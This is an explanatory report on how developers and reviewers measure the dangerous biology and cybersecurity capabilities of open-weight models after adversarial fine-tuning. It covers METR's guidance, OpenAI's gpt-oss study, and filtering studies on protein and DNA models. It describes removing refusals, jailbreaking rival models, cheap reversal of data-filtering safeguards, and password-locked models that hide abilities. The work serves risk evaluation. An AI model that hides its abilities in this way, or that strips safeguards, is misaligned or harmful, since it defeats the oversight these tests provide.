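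METR treats tradeoffs separately because a fix for one task can cause problems on another. Telling the overcautious model to check less would help it finish, but might make it miss a serious mistake on a different task.

Refusals count as spurious because they are easy to remove and the same fix works on nearly any task. As a practical test, METR also asks whether an attentive non-expert could spot and correct the problem. Someone who knows no virology can see that a model has declined to answer a virology question, but could not tell whether its explanation of a failed experiment was wrong.

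OpenAI's practice of marking refusals as correct is a version of METR's third option at test time. It works for single questions but is crude for long tasks, where an early refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the later steps. Correcting the refused step and letting the model continue is more informative. For multiple-choice tests, the software in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the start of its response and takes the most likely letter as the answer, even if the model was most likely to refuse. This needs no extra training, but it could underrate a model that does better when it reasons before answering.

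In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the cybersecurity failures to general weaknesses in working as an agent. The model misjudged how long a command could run, made errors in calling its tools, guessed an answer when it should have kept going, and abandoned promising approaches. Under METR's guidelines, formatting errors and giving up with plenty of allowance left are usually spurious failures, while dropping an approach too soon is a tradeoff. The guidelines call for correcting spurious failures and rerunning those tasks. Wallace and colleagues do not describe doing this, so their scores may be somewhat lower than METR's procedure would have produced.

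The categories leave room for judgement, and an evaluator who wanted a low score could call ambiguous failures real. METR therefore wants a written explanation for every failed run, which an outside reviewer can compare with the transcript. It also has a rule against abuse, which is that excluding or repeating runs because of spurious failures should never lower the total score. METR has not confirmed by experiment that failures fall naturally into these three groups.

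### Why a score can come out too high

A model with a browser can look up solutions to the test. For its cybersecurity challenges, OpenAI used o3 to search repeatedly for websites with solutions or source code, and blocked everything it found. It also blocked nearly any page that contained a challenge's name and any page that contained its flag. For biology, it blocked a list of sites, ran a classifier over the model's browsing records to look for cheating, and had people review the suspected cases. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating with the browser in the cybersecurity runs.

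Blocking websites does not stop a model from using solutions it memorised before the test. OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges were public, and some of their solutions may have been in the original training data. Memorised solutions would raise scores both before and after fine-tuning, so they would distort the measured gain less than the final score.

METR's approach is to write tasks with no public solution and filter the training data. Evaluators who still suspect memorisation should look for direct evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, or a high score from a model that shows little understanding of the task. On some tasks, a complete working program at the first attempt is suspicious, because a model that had not memorised the solution would need to do some debugging. METR does not accept a surprisingly high score alone as sufficient evidence, because evaluators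 could then discard results that show a model is dangerous.

Similarity between training and test tasks is harder to rule out than exact copies. LAB-Bench, one public source of OpenAI's biology training questions, is also the source of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped make one of the training sets and two of the tests. The model may therefore have become familiar with the style of the questions, though this doesn't mean that answers leaked. TroubleshootingBench is a useful check because different authors wrote it from unpublished material.

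A public benchmark also stops being a fair test of a model once the model has trained on it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP in its training data, so those parts could no longer give a fair score for the fine-tuned model.

### Why a score can come out too low

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and patchy. The cybersecurity set, for example, covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The most direct check is to add data and see whether the held-out score rises. If it is still rising when the data runs out, an attacker with more data would probably do better. If the score levels off, the result is less clear, because a different kind of data might still raise it.

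OpenAI's tools were also basic. Other researchers have improved results with scaffolding that tracks progress and assigns subtasks to other copies of the model, but OpenAI did not build anything so elaborate. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques matched the gains from using five to twenty times more training compute, so poor tools can make a model perform much worse. OpenAI did test some other methods, including letting the model propose several next steps and choose among them, and plotted how scores changed with more attempts.

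Fine-tuning may also be the wrong way to supply knowledge the model lacks. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data, and Wallace and colleagues think that restoring it through further pre-training might achieve more than reinforcement learning alone.

Too much work on the development set can also lower the test score. If evaluators adjust the model and its tools to suit thirty particular tasks, those adjustments may hurt performance on others. A development score far above the test score is a warning sign, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, METR suggests testing a version that is less closely fitted to the development tasks. If that version does better on the test set, overfitting has lowered the score.

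Success rates should be near 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest, so many failures on easy tasks suggest that something is wrong with the elicitation. Successes on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass them. Scores that vary widely on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, also need an explanation, which could be, for example, an ambiguous instruction or a tool that sometimes crashes.

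METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Good elicitation should get the same score with and without the password. A more expensive check is to have a second team try to beat the first team's result.

### Comparing the score with other models and with experts

A score is easier to interpret when compared with other models' scores. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below the High capability level. It used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for cybersecurity.

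It also tested three open-weight competitors, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them or giving them the same tools. This favors gpt-oss in the comparison. If a competitor matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without fine-tuning, then releasing gpt-oss probably adds little to what attackers already have. If gpt-oss scores higher, the extra training could be the reason.

Comparisons like these go out of date quickly. Since OpenAI treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as High, a new open model could score below all of it and still be High. Open models have also improved. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cybersecurity tasks in the summer of 2026. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases,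 each only slightly better than the last, could reach High without any single release seeming to matter. This is a good reason to compare each model with a fixed standard as well as with its rivals.

Human experts can provide a baseline, but whether a model counts as expert-level can depend on how evaluators calculate the expert score. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, while the answers that experts chose most often scored 80%. In the model card, OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat 63% and none beat 80%. OpenAI had no human baseline for cybersecurity, but it expected that a professional could solve all the simulated networks and most of the contest challenges.

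### METR's review and the missing threshold

METR reviewed the method while OpenAI could still change it. It saw an early draft with preliminary results from a different model, o4-mini, along with a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from the fine-tuned o4-mini. It could also question the researchers. OpenAI wanted only recommendations about elicitation and additional tests, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether it should be released. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR removed a reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says it did not change its conclusions.

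Of METR's 17 recommendations, seven were about elicitation, six about additional tests, one about a safeguard and three about further information. METR reports that OpenAI counts nine as adopted, although METR's table adds up to eight. The model card gives only combined totals for all outside reviewers, with 11 of 22 recommendations acted on.

METR rated six of its recommendations as high-urgency, and considers five of those implemented and one partly addressed. The five asked OpenAI to:

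- check that its ProtocolQA results were robust
- train on biology data more like ProtocolQA
- show how scores change with more computing at test time
- state its assumptions about the adversary
- separate refusals from lack of ability

ProtocolQA received so much attention because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR therefore thought the result might determine whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had also overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

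An attacker would want the model to be good at finding mistakes in protocols, so leaving that skill untrained would understate the risk. That supports the request for training data more like ProtocolQA, but practice on similar questions might improve the ProtocolQA score without making the model much more useful in a laboratory. OpenAI added protocols with deliberate mistakes to the training data and added TroubleshootingBench to the tests. Gains on both tests would be better evidence of a real skill than a gain on ProtocolQA alone, which would suggest that the model had learned the test.

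OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It described its decision as a holistic process that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them or how it had set them. Readers can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with o3 and human experts, but not what combination of scores would have led OpenAI to call it High.

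OpenAI has since become more open about the individual numbers. Three of the four High biology thresholds in its GPT-6 Astra system card (54%, 80% and 36.4%) match expert baselines in the gpt-oss documents. But Astra missed the 54% threshold and still counts as High, so a model does not have to pass all four tests. OpenAI has not explained how many it would have to pass, or which ones.

Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds and not revise them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that they share any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a general protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting the results. Either approach would make it harder for a developer to move the threshold after seeing the score.

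Governments could also set the threshold. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, criticises developers for measuring safety privately against their own standards. It reports that a US executive order of June 2, 2026 directs federal agencies to develop a process for testing advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". That would take the decision away from the developer, but the testing process will be classified, so most outside researchers still won't be able to check it.

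## How much did fine-tuning add in biology?

In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, extra training on biology contributed less overall than removing refusals or adding a web browser. It raised the model's scores on four tests by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points. Removing refusals had already raised one of those scores from 0% to 62.5%, and a web browser had added up to 8.4 points. But the researchers didn't try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and later experiments on other models suggest that doing so can require few resources.

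### Four tests and their expert baselines

Three of the tests (tacit knowledge, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench) also appear in OpenAI's later results for GPT-6 Astra. The fourth, Gryphon Free Response, has long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Another AI model grades the answers against detailed rubrics, and the expert baseline is only about 20%.

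The baselines for tacit knowledge (80%) and ProtocolQA (54%) are the experts' consensus scores. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions. The 19 PhD scientists OpenAI tested on it had a median score of only 42%. The TroubleshootingBench baseline of 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts.

The table gives the scores, in per cent, that Wallace and colleagues reported. Each version of gpt-oss includes the changes made in the versions to its left. The o3 column is for a helpful-only version with a browser.

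| Test | Released | Refusals removed | Browser added | Biology training added | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The fine-tuned model trails o3 on all four tests. According to the paper's text, it leads by one point on tacit knowledge, but the paper's chart shows it 1.2 points behind. The two models are practically tied on that test and on Gryphon, while o3 is clearly better on the protocol tests.

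The fine-tuned model scored more than three times the expert baseline on Gryphon, but the format may explain part of that gap, because a rubric rewards long answers that mention everything, and language models write those easily. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis from a group that tracks AI progress, argues that poor results on such benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, while strong results are highly ambiguous. By that standard, most of the reassurance about gpt-oss came from the two protocol tests.

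### Where the gain came from

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser, and the scores support this. Scores rose by 83.6 points in total across the four tests, with 58.2 from removing refusals, 16.8 from the browser and 8.6 from the biology training.

Nearly all the gain from removing refusals comes from Gryphon, where the released model refused every question. The other three tests consist mostly of harmless questions that the released model already answered. On those three tests, removing refusals lowered the average score by 1.4 points, the browser raised it by 4.1, and the biology training raised it by 1.3.

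The browser helped most with tacit knowledge, which is plausible for questions that depend on obscure facts. It may also have hidden some of the effect of the biology training, because learning a fact the model could have looked up doesn't change its score. None of the four versions had the biology training without the browser, so the small gain in the final step measures what the training added for an attacker with web access, and may understate how much biology the model learned.

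Protocol debugging improved least, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for it. The biology training added 2.6 points on ProtocolQA, or about three questions out of 108, which was less than the 4 points the model had lost when OpenAI removed its refusals. On TroubleshootingBench, the training added 1.1 points, or about half a question out of 52.

Differences this small could be chance. For a single run of 108 questions with a true success rate of 25%, the standard error is

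√(0.25 × 0.75 / 108) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 percentage points. Repeated runs and the use of the same questions for every version reduce the uncertainty, but 2.6 points is still weak evidence that the targeted training worked at all.

o3 scored 11 points higher on ProtocolQA than the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so a higher score was possible. Fine-tuning may have fallen short because the training data was too artificial. OpenAI had used o3 to insert mistakes into procedures from the internet, and these mistakes may not resemble those in ProtocolQA. It's also possible that finding such mistakes depends on a general ability that a short period of extra training can't supply.

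OpenAI also tried majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and its most common answer is scored. This did not improve the score. Voting helps when the model usually gives the right answer but sometimes gives others. It hurts when the model occasionally gives the right answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often. The flat result suggests that these effects cancelled out or that the model rarely changed its answer. According to METR, the tacit knowledge test was the only biology test for which OpenAI published this kind of analysis. Voting would be harder to use on the protocol tests because two correct short answers can be worded differently.

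### How gpt-oss compared with rival open models

OpenAI wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers something they couldn't already download. The fairest comparison in its results leaves out the browser and the biology training, because the rival models had neither. For Gryphon, the researchers got answers from the rival models by using jailbreaks and by sampling repeatedly and discarding refusals.

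| Test | gpt-oss, refusals removed | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 67.0 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 62.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 22.5 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

On every test except TroubleshootingBench, at least one rival beat gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that, on most evaluations, some existing open model nearly matched even the fine-tuned gpt-oss. That is clearly true for tacit knowledge and Gryphon, and arguable for ProtocolQA, where the fine-tuned model led by 4.4 points. On TroubleshootingBench it led by 7.3 points, so gpt-oss did offer something new there.

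Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model, so they fine-tuned none of them. Their test of Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to be DeepSeek R1 with browsing added, suggests how much difference equal treatment might have made. It scored 75.5% on tacit knowledge, 6.8 points above R1 alone and almost the same as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Kimi K2 would score about 81%, just above the expert consensus, if browsing helped it as much. The actual gain might well be smaller, but gpt-oss's narrow lead on this test probably comes from its browser.

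The unequal treatment exaggerates what the release added to attackers' options, so it is a conservative way to answer OpenAI's question. But the study did not measure what a determined attacker could get from Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, which might themselves be dangerous after fine-tuning.

SecureBio ran four further tests for OpenAI, and these did give R1 a browser:

- a test of the knowledge needed to work with selected human pathogens
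- a 200-question test of basic molecular biology methods
- 101 text-only questions from its virology troubleshooting test, since gpt-oss can't read images
- World-Class Biology, 70 open questions on expertise that only a few specialists have

On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above R1. OpenAI's model card places gpt-oss below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", but that judgement also covers design exercises, agent tasks and expert red teaming, so both findings can be right. If they are, o3 was better at longer and more open-ended work, which matters more to someone attempting a real project than a question-and-answer score does. SecureBio didn't test Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking because they came out after it had finished.

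### Can fine-tuning restore knowledge that was filtered out?

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and cut several other biology datasets in it by about half. An attacker might try to reverse both steps by training the model on the missing documents.

To gauge how much biology capability gpt-oss could regain, OpenAI compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in the same way. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that restoring the data might not be a quick way for attackers to improve gpt-oss's biology capability.

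This comparison is suggestive but indirect. The models differ in other ways, which could have hidden an effect. Halving a dataset also leaves plenty to learn from, since the same facts tend to appear in many documents. The comparison is weaker evidence about the material that OpenAI removed completely. Training gpt-oss on that material would have been the direct test.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did run a direct test, on smaller models. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the same amount of text. They used unfiltered text for one model. For others, they removed documents related to biological threats, first flagging any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a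 shorter final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase the researchers used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them.

The filtered models did poorly on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the public test of hazardous knowledge, and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards that developers add after the main training, such as refusals, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

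Ten thousand steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For this attack that comes to

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is about ten hours' work for one high-end chip. The original training used 550 billion tokens, so the attack costs less than a thousandth as much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reach a similar figure from the reported running times. They put the cost of a single attack at about $50, and describe the safeguard as reversible for less than $100.

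That price applies only if the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Someone has to find and select the 300 million tokens of text, which is roughly the length of two thousand books. Filtering could therefore stop a novice working alone, but it would hardly slow down the adversary in the gpt-oss study, who has a seven-figure budget and can collect data.

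An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because O'Brien and colleagues found that such models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this. But no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. An evaluator who tests a filtered model without a browser may therefore be measuring a lack of knowledge that any user could make up for with a search engine.

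The original models were weak, and even the unfiltered one got only about half of the four-option WMDP-Bio questions right. The best evidence on whether a large modern model would be harder or easier to restore comes from biology models that don't use human language.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Biological sequence models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They can predict, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein working. Developers usually publish the weights. Refusal training has no obvious equivalent for models that take sequences instead of requests, and the main safeguard has been filtering the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, other animals and plants).

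Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the viruses missing from its training data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next part of a sequence. To test whether the model generalised, they held out one species and trained on its relatives in the same genus. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, perplexity on the held-out species fell to the level of harmless sequences from the original training data.

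Generalising to a more distant group was much harder. With an entire genus held out, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning reduced perplexity by about 20% in one virus family, but it remained higher than for the harmless sequences. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations on viral proteins, measured by the correlation between its ranking of mutations and the ranking from laboratory experiments. Fine-tuning for 28.9 chip-hours raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. This brought Evo 2 close to ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses, but that correlation is still weak, and ESM-2 is a weak standard for comparison. More worryingly, some of the information was already in Evo 2 before fine-tuning. A simple formula fitted to the original model's internal activity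 could predict mutation effects about as well as an unfiltered model.

These results don't show how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included viral proteins. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

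Filtering viral proteins out of the training data had a larger effect on larger models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but by only 0.071 for the filtered one. On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally. A filter that looks ineffective on a small model may therefore have a real effect on a large one.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then reversed the effect at every model size. For the largest model, matching its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral sequences took 12 to 20 chip-hours, or $47 to $79. The recovery seems to have been more than superficial, because when the researchers trained both models further on laboratory measurements, the recovered one scored within 0.001 of its counterpart on viral mutations. The recovered model lost a little accuracy on non-viral proteins, which an attacker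 would be unlikely to care about.

The cost of recovery rose with model size because the larger models, though they learned faster, had more to regain. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That may be true for small groups, but even at a thousand times the cost, the computing for the attack would come to less than $80,000. The result also comes from only one training run per model and one kind of model.

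Restricting access to data may be a better way to hinder misuse. Filtering out particular virus families mostly affected predictions about those families, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning carries over poorly between genera. An attacker therefore needs data on the target or its close relatives. Maiwald and colleagues see this as encouraging for proposals to control access to the most sensitive data, although most relevant protein data is already public. Neither study measures the ability to cause harm, and nobody has yet worked out how a higher correlation translates into biological risk.

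### Biology scores since 2025

The gpt-oss scores are now mainly of historical interest. Biology training raised gpt-oss's score on TroubleshootingBench by 1.1 points, to 25.7%. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on the same benchmark, even with its refusals marked as wrong. It also beat the fine-tuned gpt-oss by 13 points on ProtocolQA. The models differ in many ways besides release date, but general progress has evidently raised these scores far more than OpenAI's specialised training did.

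Models now normally score above the expert baseline. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. On World-Class Biology, it scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship. SecureBio has also tested AI agents on computational steps from laboratory work. In its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the agents consistently matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented procedures.

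In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The group with models did better, and on some tasks beat experts, despite the models' safeguards. One of the models was o3, which OpenAI had used as its example of a model below the High threshold. The tasks were all on paper or a computer, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI misclassified o3. But it does make a finding that a model is "no better than o3" less reassuring than it was in August 2025.

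For newer open models, removing safeguards may matter more than it did for gpt-oss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap in dangerous capabilities between versions with and without safeguards grew with model size. Open models are now months behind closed ones in biology, so a repeat of OpenAI's experiment would probably start from scores near or above the old expert baselines. The 2025 tests would leave little room to detect a gain from fine-tuning, so evaluators would need longer practical tasks.

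## How much did fine-tuning add in cybersecurity?

In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, training on hacking puzzles raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles so slightly that chance could explain the difference. The trained model still could not break into any practice network without hints. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported that an attacker could improve a hacking agent by more than 40% for under $36, but most of that gain came from letting the agent try again, which OpenAI's starting score already accounted for.

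### Puzzles and practice networks

OpenAI's test set had more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, including flawed websites, programs that the solver has to take apart, and broken encryption. An in-house expert sorted the challenges into high school, collegiate and professional levels. All the collegiate and professional challenges require at least two exploitation steps in sequence, and solving them takes more than copying a textbook example.

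The solver of such a puzzle knows that a weakness exists and roughly where to look. A real attacker often knows neither.

A cyber range is closer to a real attack. It is an emulated network in which the model must plan a route to a goal, find weaknesses along the way and use them in the right order. OpenAI had four easy ranges and one of medium difficulty, which imitates an online retailer. It ran each range in three ways: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code. The assisted runs help show whether a model that scores zero alone may be missing just one idea or is far from succeeding.

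Wallace and colleagues point out that even these ranges are simpler than a real company's network. They treat a low score as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks, but they don't treat a high score as proof that the model has reached OpenAI's High threshold.

### The score on professional challenges

Reinforcement learning on the 264 training challenges slightly raised gpt-oss's score on the held-out professional challenges, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the original model's score. According to OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3.

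Every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints. The wording of OpenAI's paper suggests that some attempts succeeded with hints, but OpenAI's model card reports that none did. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's are for the released version, which might explain the difference.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Wallace and colleagues resampled the attempts at each challenge, which accounts for chance variation between attempts but not in the selection of challenges. They also labeled the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile a 95% interval, when it is a 90% interval. Wider intervals would make it even harder to show that training helped, and harder to rule out a gain of several points.

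The zeros on the ranges need similar care. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If a model had a 2% chance of solving a particular range on each attempt, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

An attacker who could make 100 attempts at that range would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Since gpt-oss failed on all five ranges, its average success rate is unlikely to be as high as 2% (0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05). The result is therefore good evidence that the model was weak at this kind of work in general, but weaker evidence about how it would do on any one network.

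### Why the training added so little

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, and neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these cyber tests. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use the browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. This is not very surprising, since OpenAI had blocked the pages with solutions, and solving a puzzle without them mostly means working through an unfamiliar program.

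Without those two sources of improvement, the gain in biology looks similar to the small gain in cybersecurity, because the biology training itself added only about two points per test on average.

Most failures came from gpt-oss's general weaknesses as an agent, and on the ranges it also used the hints too little. The model had already been trained extensively for agent work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred challenges made little difference. But the small size of the training set could explain the result equally well. Training on many more challenges, including hard ones, would help distinguish the two explanations.

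OpenAI tried other ways to raise the score, but none added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. One was supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions. In another, a form of best-of-*k* selection, gpt-oss proposed several next commands at each step and chose the one it rated best. The weakness of this method is that the model judges its own proposals, and a model that abandons promising approaches will probably also fail to pick them from a list.

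### Trying again until something works

An attacker with the flag in reach doesn't need the model to judge anything, because success is obvious. The attacker can run the same model repeatedly and keep the one attempt that works. Evaluators measure this with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If they run *n* attempts at a challenge and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

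pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random include no success. The score for a whole test is the average over its challenges.

OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. A challenge that the model solved once in 16 attempts has a single-attempt success rate of about 6% but a pass@12 of 75%, and one solved twice has a pass@12 of 95%. Training that made gpt-oss more reliable on challenges it could already solve occasionally would have barely moved the score. The small gain shows that training enabled the model to solve few new challenges, but it is much less informative about how much training would help an attacker who gets only one try and so needs a reliable model.

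Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repetition alone could take gpt-oss. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the researchers used

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where an α below 1 discounts the later attempts. To take invented numbers, let *p* be 7% and α be 0.5. Twelve attempts then give a score of about 22%, and it takes about 367 to reach 75%. If the attempts were independent, 20 would be enough.

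OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. (The caption to the relevant chart gives a 50% target instead, without explanation.) Wallace and colleagues call the method naive, and it does rest on a strong assumption that every challenge is eventually solvable, since the formula approaches 100% as attempts increase. If gpt-oss had no chance on 30% of the challenges, no number of attempts would get it to 75%.

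Whether 367 attempts are practical depends on the target. Someone searching open-source code for flaws can work on a private copy and lose only computing time with each failure. On a live system, an attacker may get locked out of an account or set off an alarm long before the 367th attempt. Wei and colleagues describe this as the difference between non-stateful environments, which the attacker can reset or copy, and stateful ones, which retain the effects of earlier attempts. OpenAI expects most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. Such attackers would have the resources to make hundreds of attempts, so needing 367 would do little to stop them when they can work on private copies.

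### How $36 of computing produced a 40% gain

Wei and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, and ran it in an existing program for solving capture-the-flag challenges. Their main benchmark, InterCode CTF, comes from a competition for high school students. After removing ten broken tasks, they used 54 for development and kept 36 for testing. The agent could learn only from its own attempts and whether each one found the flag, with no help from experts or stronger models.

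The agent solved an average of 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. A relative gain of 40% means a score of at least 81%, or about 23 percentage points more. The attacker's budget was eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which the researchers priced at less than $36.

The table shows the result of each change, calculated from the study's counts of failed tasks. The calculated single-attempt baseline was 55% in one set of runs and 58% in another.

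| Change to the agent | Attempts | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 55–58% |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | 1 | 53% |
| Longer fine-tuning on the same successes | 1 | 54% |
| Workflow rewritten by the model | 1 | 63% |
| None | 10 | 81% |
| Prompt revised after each failure | up to 10 | 81% |

Fine-tuning did not visibly improve the test score when the model had a single attempt at each task. The researchers collected 33 successful attempts on the development tasks and trained the model to imitate them. They report that the shorter training improved the score for every number of attempts, but their own failure counts show a slight decline on one attempt. A single task changes the score by nearly three percentage points, so the safest conclusion is that the training made no measurable difference. The training also used 7.1 of the eight chip-hours, and the same budget would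 have allowed up to 33 ordinary attempts per task.

Longer training also made the model more likely to get stuck repeating one command, and its attempts became less varied. Retries help only if the model does something different on some of them, so fine-tuning can raise a model's score on one attempt but lower its score over many. An evaluator who measures only one of these scores could overestimate or underestimate how much the training helped.

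Letting the model rewrite its own workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to reach an answer, worked better than changing its weights. Wei and colleagues considered prompt revision the most dangerous option. In prompt revision, the model read the record of each failed attempt and wrote itself advice for the next one. This beat plain repetition throughout, but by less than one task out of 36 after ten attempts. Anyone could get the great majority of the headline gain by simply rerunning the model.

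The starting score therefore explains much of the disagreement with OpenAI. Wei and colleagues compared many attempts with one, while OpenAI compared pass@12 before and after training. If Wei and colleagues had compared ten attempts using prompt revision with ten ordinary attempts, revision would have added less than a percentage point, which is about as unimpressive as OpenAI's result.

The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. High school challenges include many tasks that a middling model can solve only some of the time, and retries help most on those. OpenAI no longer reports results on its own high school set because the challenges are too easy to be informative. On a harder set of 200 university competition challenges, Wei and colleagues' agent solved 5.1 on average with ten rounds of interaction and 6.8 with thirty. That is a relative gain of a third but less than one percentage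 point. When scores are this low, a relative figure can make a very small improvement look large.

Qwen2.5-Coder also had more to gain from simple fixes than gpt-oss, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning and agent work. Qwen2.5-Coder was initially losing about three tasks per run because it formatted its output incorrectly. After ten rounds of prompt revision, that number had fallen to 0.2.

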